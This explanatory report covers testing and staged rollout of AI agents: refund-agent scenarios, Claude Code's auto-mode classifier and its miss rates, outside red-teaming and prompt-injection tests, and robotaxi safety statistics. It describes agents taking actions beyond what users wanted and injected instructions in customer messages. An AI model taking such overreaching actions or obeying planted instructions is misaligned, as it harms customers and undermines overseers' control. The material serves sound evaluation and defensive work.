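Aviation, medical devices and cars have standards for testing software before release, but business agents have no equivalent. Two proposals from 2026 cover most of the testing steps: the reliability profiles that Hsu and colleagues designed for banks, and the "trust certificate" in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*.

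### The old envelope and the new one

Before the change, the agent only reads orders and messages and drafts replies. Afterward, it can also propose a refund of up to $50 for a lost parcel, once per order, to the card the customer paid with. An employee must approve each refund before the money is sent.

The description also needs a list of forbidden actions, such as refunding late parcels, paying a different card or splitting a large refund into several small ones. Hsu and colleagues require both lists. In their example of a bank agent that reviews financial-crime alerts, the agent may recommend a decision but may not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list forbidden actions, which leaves a coding agent to infer its scope from context.

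The written envelope should match what the agent's account can do. Hsu and colleagues describe a case in which a policy allows only read access but the agent's credentials also let it make changes. Their profile would record the conflict, and a later test would check what the agent can actually change. If the retailer's payments account can send $5,000, the $50 limit may exist only in the agent's instructions. The retailer should then cap the account itself or test the agent as one that can pay out $5,000.

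### What the refund tool makes possible

On its own, the tool lets the agent propose a payment. The retailer can find the less obvious possibilities by pairing the tool with everything the agent could already do:

- With order records, it can refund the wrong order.
- With customer messages, it can act on a false claim or a hidden instruction.
- With drafts, it can tell a customer that money is on the way before anyone has approved it.
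- With an unreliable payment service, it can try again after an error and pay twice.

Testing each ability separately would miss some of these problems. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that each output in a chain of steps becomes the next input, so ordinary variation in one answer can have much larger effects later. Even without that effect, errors add up. If a refund takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all five right only about 90% of the time. The tests therefore need to cover the whole task, from the customer's message to the payment.

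### Writing scenarios with a known right answer

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails, the checks between an agent and its tools, by keeping the operation the same and changing only whether the agent has permission. For example, two refunds can be identical as payments even though only one is allowed.

The retailer can write similar pairs. In one scenario, a customer asks for $40 back, and the carrier confirms that the parcel is lost. In the other, the order, the amount and the message are the same, but the carrier's record shows that the parcel arrived. An agent that always pays or always refuses will fail one of the two. Testers should check the result in the payment records, because the agent's reply may describe a refund that never happened.

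The retailer first has to decide on the right answers, which can be difficult. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether an agent had permission to make each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They reached no clear yes-or-no majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority matched the benchmark's official answer 72 times. If three employees cannot agree on whether a refund is allowed, the refund policy is unclear, and the retailer should fix it before testing. Otherwise the testers may decide what the rule was after seeing what the agent did.

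Tests of each limit need scenarios just above and just below it. Hsu and colleagues also recommend cases with conflicting instructions, out-of-date data, tool failures and slow handovers to a person. An agent tested only on straightforward requests may do well without showing that it will stop when it should.

### Setting the pass marks

The pass marks in this table are illustrative. They are strict where a mistake would send money to the wrong place and looser where it would only give an employee more work.

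| Scenario | Right result | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 parcel is lost, and the carrier confirms it | Propose $40 to the original card | 57 of 60 runs |
| The order and message are the same, but the parcel arrived | Propose nothing and pass the case to an employee | 60 of 60 |
| A lost parcel cost $50.01 | Pass the case to an employee | 60 of 60 |
| A message contains an instruction to refund someone else's order | Ignore the instruction and flag the message | 60 of 60, with varied wording |
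| The payment service fails halfway through | Check whether the money went out before trying again | 60 of 60 |
| The old tests of summaries and drafts | Do as well as before | No more errors than the old version on the same cases |

The agent has to repeat each scenario because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a single run will probably miss it. Running the scenario 60 times gives about a 95% chance of exposing the fault, though it could still miss rarer ones.

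The old tests belong in the table because a new tool can affect work that nobody meant to change. Once the agent can propose refunds, for example, it might start promising them in replies about damaged goods.

A single overall score would hide the failures that matter most. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios, sends one that scores between 80% and 95% to a person for review, and blocks anything lower. If 5 of the retailer's 100 scenarios contained hidden instructions, an agent that obeyed all five could still score 95% and be approved. Hsu and colleagues avoid this with "floors", minimum results that the agent must reach however well it does elsewhere. They also want the company to set the floors before the tests begin, as Waymo's Safety Board does with its targets.

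The retailer should run the tests on a copy of the payment system with no real money and approve every proposed refund automatically. If a careful employee rejected the bad ones, the tests would measure the agent and that employee together rather than the agent alone. The retailer can test its employees separately by planting wrong proposals.

### Tying the result to a version

A pass applies only to the configuration the retailer tested. Hsu and colleagues would record the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the list of tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the person responsible and the date.

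The trust certificate would use a cryptographic signature to tie the results to particular versions of the agent's code, model and "ontology" (a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules). A change to any of these would invalidate the certificate. However, someone in finance could give the agent's payments account wider rights without changing any of the three. The longer record that Hsu and colleagues propose would cover that change if someone checked the account.

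Researchers who compare agents already face this problem. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested three Claude models with version 2.1.206 of Claude Code. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, did not work with that version, so the researchers tested it with version 2.1.220 and recorded the exception. They did not count the earlier connection failures against the model. Without that record, a reader could mistake a difference between software versions for a difference between models.

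Test results can go out of date even when the configuration stays the same. Richard and colleagues note that an agent with memory is not the same system from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Hsu and colleagues therefore have the profiles in their examples expire after one month, or sooner if there is a material change. The retailer could also clear the agent's memory between customers to keep it closer to the version that passed the tests.

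Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about how an agent system will behave. Narrower claims can be supported if the methods are mature enough. No set of tests could establish a claim as broad as "The agent handles refunds safely", but the retailer could reasonably claim that a named version met its pass marks for lost parcels worth up to $50.

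### How far the proposals have been tested

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* compared test scenarios that a language model wrote under four conditions, using insurance, healthcare and finance as examples. When the model was given a structured description of the industry's rules, its scenarios covered 48% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33% when it was given a set of imaginary users. But coverage was 41% when it was given only the agent's role and industry, and the difference between 41% and 48% could be due to chance.

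The best result was also far below the 95% coverage that the framework requires. When the researchers planted 25 faults in agents, the rule-based scenarios exposed 40% of them, and they found no significant advantage for any method of writing scenarios. A language model did the judging, and one of the two authors founded the company that develops the platform.

No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark. The deployment gate, which would stop an uncertified agent from going live, is still only a design. The paper illustrates why testing matters with a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent handled 27 customer applications correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting removed the accents from Vietnamese names.

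There is less evidence for the reliability profiles. Hsu and colleagues report no pilots, and the first phase of their plan will test whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. They have not yet settled how often to repeat a test.

They do have a useful rule for combining strong and weak evidence. Each of a profile's four parts (autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls) is at level 1 if the company has only described it, level 2 if the company has tested it, and level 3 if an independent assessor has. The profile's overall level is the lowest of the four. If an outside firm tested the retailer's refund limits but nobody tested whether employees read what they approve, the profile would stay at level 1.

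### Auto mode and approval fatigue

The best-documented real case is Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews most actions instead of the user.

Anthropic built auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%.

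If nearly every command is harmless, a careful reviewer will approve nearly every command, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. This suggests that they review plans more carefully than commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

In auto mode, fixed rules let routine actions such as reading files go ahead. The classifier reviews most other actions in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower review then re-examines anything the first check flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also does not receive tool results, such as web pages, because they could contain hostile instructions.

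When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### The figures at launch

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch:

| Test set | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
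| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The slower review cut the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but let more of the dangerous ones through. The company chose how much interruption to accept, and another might have chosen differently. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

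In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Paired scenarios would be a good way to test for this mistake.

Given this result, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. In the launch announcement, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

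### The case for making it the default

Five months later, Anthropic argued that most people did not review actions carefully enough for that second comparison to matter. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same ones (89%).

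Auto mode would also have blocked all but six of the 143 dangerous commands that the testers caught, so using both checks would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a pattern consistent with approval fatigue.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even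 if both kinds of review worked equally well.

Outside firms did some of the testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, another testing company, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no permission checks.

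### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic designed or commissioned all of these tests, and it benefits when customers let its agent work longer. The software developer Simon Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported at launch.

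The human baseline may also be weak. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. A developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Another study suggests that people can do much better in different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of them outside its assigned task. The published figures imply that people who approved every action themselves blocked roughly 60% of the overreach. Automated review blocked about 54%, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

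Participants who wrote rules in advance blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had set most of their rules to "ask", and although they saw fewer prompts, they were no stricter in answering them and approved most of the overreach.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, the actions were everyday ones such as spending money and sending messages, and the automated reviewer was not Claude Code's. But they show that 14% is not a fixed measure of human attention, so a company that wants to replace its own reviewers needs to know how many mistakes those reviewers catch.

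The August comparison also measures only how well the reviewer catches dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught them all, so the 89% figure should be read alongside the share of harmless commands wrongly blocked. Anthropic did not update that share in August or publish a new result for the 52 overreaching actions. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure does not separate correct blocks from mistakes.

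The classifier has also changed. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch but now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Recent versions of Claude Code also let users choose another model for it. The March figures therefore come from an older version of the classifier.

The evidence supports auto mode for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, as users did at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. There is also reasonable support for its use by people who approve prompts out of habit. The evidence does not show that the classifier is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

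The retailer should be cautious about using these results to justify automatic refunds. The engineers Vorwerck interviewed at two companies don't let the agent contact other people without their approval, but a support agent's job is to deal with other people. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were also clearly dangerous as written. But a $40 refund looks the same whether the parcel was lost or delivered, so a reviewer has to check the carrier's record.

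## What a clean record proves

Operators test a change before making it, but they often justify it by citing the record since the previous change. Suppose the retailer's agent has proposed 2,000 refunds, an employee has checked every one and found no mistakes, and a manager now wants to turn on auto-approve. A robotaxi company argues similarly when it cites the miles its cars have driven without injuring anyone. How much a clean record proves depends first on how many chances there were for something to go wrong.

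### The rule of three

If a system has the same probability of failing, p, in every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. That chance is 5% when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n clean trials. The retailer runs each test scenario 60 times, so by the same rule, 60 clean runs put the bound at about 3/60, or 5%.

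The bound means that a system with a failure rate of 3/n or more would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/n. It also isn't an estimate of the true rate, which could be far lower or even zero. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

| Clean record | 95% upper bound | What that rate would mean |
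|---|---|---|
| 25,000 test miles with no injury crash | 120 injury crashes per million miles | About 32 times the human rate where Waymo operates |
| 275 million miles with no deaths | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | The US average for human drivers in 2013 |
| 2,000 refunds with no mistakes | 0.15% of refunds | About 75 bad refunds in the next 50,000 |

The first row uses 25,000 miles, California's minimum for a permit amendment. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on surface streets in the places where its cars operate. At that rate, an average driver would have a 91% chance of covering 25,000 miles without an injury crash, and a driver with ten times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance. A company would need about 800,000 clean miles to bring the upper bound down to the human rate.

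Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles falls short of that too. Even if Tesla would have counted every injury crash as notable, the bound is about 7.9 per million miles, roughly twice the human rate. Those miles were also spread across six cities, and for a city with an average share of them, the bound is about 47 per million.

The second row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a human-level fatality rate to within 20%, a company would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough to record about 96 deaths.

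The result is more encouraging for the retailer. If each refund is at most $50, 75 bad ones would cost no more than $3,750, which the company might happily accept to avoid approving 50,000 refunds by hand. The same 2,000 clean trials would be poor evidence for letting an agent delete customers' accounts, where even one mistake in a thousand might be too many.

### Why testing alone runs out

Aircraft designers faced this problem before robotaxi companies did. Regulators expect a critical aircraft system to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

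Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run another s hours without failing is t/(t + s), so the observer can give it only even odds of lasting another t hours, and would have to watch for a billion hours to give it even odds of lasting a billion more.

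Fixing faults found during testing improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to show up first, and the rarer ones take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to gain confidence that it hasn't is another long run of the software.

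Both papers also question the popular shortcut of combining two imperfect systems and multiplying their failure rates. If the retailer's agent makes a mistake on 1% of refunds and an AI reviewer misses 10% of mistakes, multiplying gives one undetected mistake per 1,000 refunds. But that assumes the agent's mistakes are no harder for the reviewer to spot than other mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini point to experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail together, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. An incorrect delivery record could likewise mislead both the agent and its reviewer.

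Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day but engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target falls to 1.3 years. Many office agents come close to this situation, though flight controls don't. The retailer could run thousands of simulated refund requests overnight, as long as it knew the right answer to each one and the requests resembled those from real customers.

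Testing can therefore show that a system is modestly reliable, which may be all the retailer needs, but it is not enough when failures must be extremely rare, as road deaths must be.

### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a system before it enters service, such as how they designed it and what their checks found. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with the operating record. But a standard Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify all those probabilities, so they may pick a mathematically convenient curve that implies more confidence than they have.

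The conservative Bayesian inference method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that these cars are 100 times safer than human drivers". The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the one that gives the least favorable result.

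In that example, the odds that the cars meet the goal start at 9 to 1, which leaves a 10% chance that they don't. The least favorable assumption about that 10% is that the cars are slightly worse than human drivers, because much worse cars would probably have killed someone early on. Cars that meet the goal have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while cars at about the human level have a 47% chance. A clean record is therefore about twice as likely if the cars meet the goal, which raises the odds to 19 to 1, or 95%. Kalra and Paddock's method needed 275 million miles to reach its own version of 95% confidence.

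Most of the reduction in required miles comes from starting with 90% confidence. With only 10% initial confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. If people die during the test period, the method can require far more miles than the classical one. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues needed 79 billion miles to support a claim that required 5 billion under the classical calculation.

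Someone therefore has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation, the track record of similar systems, and rigorous checks of simple safety subsystems that can stop the car. But a thorough assessment before operation can still be wrong, as Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini emphasize in *How to reason about Risk* (2024), citing the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima.

An operator can also use a clean record to justify another few months of service, without proving that the cars will meet a target over their whole lifetime. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further a fleet can drive before its chance of an accident exceeds an agreed limit. They call this distance, or the time it takes to drive it, the "confidence horizon". Safe operation extends the horizon, but a growing fleet reaches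 it sooner because it covers the same distance in less time.

### Using an old record for a new envelope

All these calculations become harder when the envelope changes. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, since a small change rarely makes a system drastically less reliable. The old record is still relevant, but it is hard to know how much to discount it.

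Zhao and colleagues worked through an example in which a company has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death and wants to open in City B. It wants to be 95% confident that the cars will be at least as safe there as an average human driver. The extra driving it needs depends on how sure it is that the cars will be no less safe in City B than in City A.

| Confidence that the cars are no less safe in City B | Further miles in City B without a death |
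|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. At 80%, City B needs more than twice as many miles as City A did, even though the company now has more evidence. This is because the company began in City A with 90% confidence that its cars met a very strict goal, while for City B it has only the weaker belief that they will probably do no worse than before.

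Salako and colleagues describe evidence that could support high confidence. If a company keeps its old system and adds an independent safety monitor, the new version should fail only where the old one also fails. A record from an old environment can also support confidence in a new one if the old environment had the same kinds of situations but more of the difficult ones. A robotaxi company might use that argument to move from a dense city center to a quiet suburb with similar roads, but not from city streets to freeways, where some situations are new.

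The retailer has the same problem with late parcels. All 2,000 of its clean refunds were for lost parcels, so they may show that the agent refunds the right card, but they provide almost no evidence about how it decides whether a parcel is late.

### How a clean record can mislead

The system may have changed even if its envelope has not. If the retailer's supplier replaced the model after 1,900 refunds, only the last 100 came from the current version. Those 100 alone give an upper bound of 3%, not 0.15%.

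Customers' behavior can change too. While an employee approves every refund, dishonest customers have some reason to expect scrutiny. If word spreads that the agent pays refunds without human approval, more of them may try false claims, and the earlier record will include few such attempts.

The retailer may also miss some mistakes, and may even record a near miss as a success. Suppose nobody had checked the 2,000 refunds and the manager knew only that there had been no complaints. A customer who receives $40 by mistake has little reason to report it. If only a third of bad refunds are reported, the upper bound triples, from 75 bad refunds in the next 50,000 to about 225.

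Even recorded failures may lack important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. They found that if a log doesn't separate these failures, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use it cautiously. The retailer should likewise record whether the agent paid someone it shouldn't have or refused an honest customer.

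An intervention can also make it unclear whether the system would have failed without it. If a car brakes and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. When an employee rejects an agent's refund, the retailer should also check whether the rejection was right. Otherwise it cannot tell how often the agent would have been wrong without the employee.

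The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. The retailer's 2,000 refunds might be 100 situations that each came up 20 times, with the agent responding the same way every time. In the worst case, that is only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises to 3%, or about 1,500 bad refunds in the next 50,000. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with office files and tools, samples whole tasks when it estimates its margins of error, so it doesn't treat test cases derived from the same task as independent.

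Robotaxis in one fleet run the same software, so their failures can also come in clusters. An average rate of blocked streets per mile would be a poor guide to what happens in the next power cut.

A good average can also hide a weakness in rare conditions. If a fleet drives a million miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury crash rate is three per million miles. But if only 10,000 of those miles were in heavy rain, the bound for heavy rain is 300 per million. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learning components in vehicles, estimates a separate failure probability for each type of situation. This makes gaps in the evidence easier to see, but each estimate rests on less data.

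### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has by far the largest public record of any robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes (about 841 fewer) than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

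| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

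For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It counts every crash in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police reports and estimates of miles driven on similar roads in the same counties. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary by neighborhood.

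Waymo also raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. That share may be higher or lower in particular cities, so the adjustment is uncertain. But without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison for crashes in which an airbag inflated, which has no such adjustment, also shows an 82% reduction.

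The human average also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, which may make Waymo look safer by comparison. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But a study with the insurer Swiss Re compared 25 million Waymo miles with insurance claims for newer cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, so car age probably explains little of the gap.

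The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

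The results varied much more by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, although the sample was small. These figures include crashes that only damaged property and end in 2024, so they don't contradict Waymo's figures for injuries. They show that the measured benefit depends on which crashes an analyst counts and how the analyst calculates the human crash rate.

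IIHS still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. It could not calculate crash rates for other companies because only Waymo had disclosed its driverless mileage. IIHS president David Harkey said the results show that, on a limited scale, the cars are safer than human drivers. But he warned that regulators could not use today's crash reporting to track safety as robotaxi fleets grow much larger.

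### What Waymo's record says about a new domain

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on surface streets in these five areas. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe such evidence as a post-deployment check on the company's earlier predictions for a specific operational design domain. The more a new domain differs from the old one, the less the record shows about it.

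Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars haven't driven enough freeway miles, so the 82% figure could not be used to predict the cars' failures in freeway construction zones. The figure also doesn't cover snow, since the areas in the data get very little. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have raised another limit, that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped.

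Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a method by its past successes. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Waymo has had a lower injury rate than human drivers in all five areas, so the formula gives it a 6 in 7 chance, or about 86%, of doing so in a sixth. That is probably too low for a new city with similar streets and weather, because the formula ignores Waymo's local testing and how far below the human rate it has been, but it could be too high for a city with long, icy winters.

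Even within the five areas, some of the numbers are small. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction. But the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone cannot show that Waymo causes fewer serious injuries there. Waymo also had none in Los Angeles, where it drove 67.1 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15.

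The totals also combine many software releases. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes and the fleet drove 2 million miles before anyone noticed, it would add only one or two crashes to a total of about 180, which would barely change the overall figure. Waymo combines releases because splitting the data would make each result less certain, and it relies on its readiness review to judge each new version.

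The crash figures omit some harms. They don't count a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it, because no crash occurred. To match police data, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing hit its car, even if its car may have contributed. A company with an excellent injury record could therefore expand into a city and still cause serious problems for the fire department there.

### Counting exposure and incidents for agents

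Miles are a reasonable measure of exposure for cars because every mile brings some chance of a crash. AI agents have no equally good unit. Tool calls are easy to count, but most may be harmless. If each refund takes ten tool calls, the retailer could describe its 2,000 clean refunds as 20,000 clean calls. The upper bound would fall from 0.15% to 0.015%, although the retailer would have no new evidence.

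A better measure is the number of times an agent could have caused a particular kind of harm. The retailer could count refund decisions for wrong payments, and messages from outsiders for prompt injection. Counting only the messages that contained an attack would be better still, because a million ordinary messages show very little about how the agent responds to hostile ones.

The retailer also has to decide how to count requests that the agent never finished. *AgentS4D* divides one of its rates by all scheduled runs and another only by runs with a conclusive result. If 500 of 2,500 refund requests ended in a software error, the retailer should report them separately rather than count them as correct decisions, since an error could leave a customer without a refund.

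The retailer also needs to define an incident. It could count every decision that a careful employee would have made differently after seeing the order and the carrier's record. The count would include bad proposals that an employee stopped before any money went out, so it would measure the agent alone, as the retailer's tests do.

For robotaxis, NHTSA collects the crash reports, Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, and outsiders can combine the two. For agents, different organizations hold different parts of the evidence. Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls measured how much agents did, but the researchers could not trace each action to its result. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey counted organizations whose agents had exceeded their permissions, but nobody can turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

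The company that runs an agent is usually in the best position to connect the agent's actions with their outcomes. A retailer whose agent issues refunds, for example, has the payment records, the complaints and the carrier's data, although it can learn only from its own customers. It could pick 300 refunds at random each month and have someone who doesn't manage the agent compare them with the carrier's records. One month with no mistakes would put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, and six such months would lower that bound to about 0.17%, provided that the agent and its work stayed the same. If the supplier replaced the model after three months, all 900 refunds checked by then would be from the old version.

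## Rolling out in stages and learning from each stage

An employee checked each of the retailer's 2,000 clean refunds before any money went out, so the retailer has little evidence of what will happen once nobody checks. The retailer can find out gradually by letting the agent act alone on a small part of the work and studying the results before adding more. Waymo does something similar when it caps a new release's mileage. Software companies have several established ways to stage a change, and each one measures something different.

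### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new system makes decisions about real work, but a person or the old system still does the work. The retailer could run its agent this way:

1. A refund request arrives, and the software saves a copy of the order and the messages.
2. The agent decides from that copy. It cannot reach the payment system, so its decision has no effect.
3. An employee handles the request as usual, without seeing what the agent decided.
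4. A second employee examines every case in which the two disagreed, and a sample of those in which they agreed.

The retailer's employees now see the agent's proposal before they approve it. People who see an answer first often go along with it, so a high approval rate can overstate how often they would have reached the same answer themselves. The second employee is needed because a disagreement doesn't show whether the agent or the first employee was wrong. Suppose the two differ on 40 of 1,000 requests, and the agent is right in 15 of them. The agent then made 25 known mistakes, plus any that the first employee also made.

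Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its handbook on running reliable services, describes a similar method for ordinary software. Engineers copy live requests to the new version and discard its responses. The chapter warns that the two versions can interfere with each other if they share data. At the retailer, an agent that opened an order after the employee had refunded it might refuse a second refund, which would look like a disagreement. The saved copy prevents this. The chapter also warns against sending artificial requests through a billing system, because that could charge real credit cards. A shadow agent with a working refund tool could likewise pay customers twice.

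Shadow running puts no customer at risk because the agent makes decisions without carrying them out. For the same reason, it cannot show whether customers who get refunds within seconds will make more claims, or whether the agent can handle a payment that fails halfway.

### Canary releases

A canary release applies a change to a small share of users or traffic first. The name comes from the canaries that miners once carried underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. The part of the service that gets the change is called the canary, and the rest is the control.

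Google gives the example of a faulty new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. This limits the harm, but it also hides the fault from anyone who watches only the overall error rate, because 1% can look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore have to record errors separately for the new version (the canary) and the existing one (the control), so that they can see the canary failing on 20% of requests while the control fails on almost none.

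The retailer could auto-approve refunds for a random 5% of customers while employees keep approving the rest. It should assign each customer, rather than each message, to a group, because the agent's first answer affects what the customer writes next. It should also run both groups at the same time, because a comparison of December under auto-approval with November under manual approval would also reflect the effect of the holiday season.

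Google adds that a canary should last at least as long as one complete unit of work. For a web page, that is a few seconds, but a refund for a lost parcel is arguably not complete until the parcel can no longer turn up, which may take weeks.

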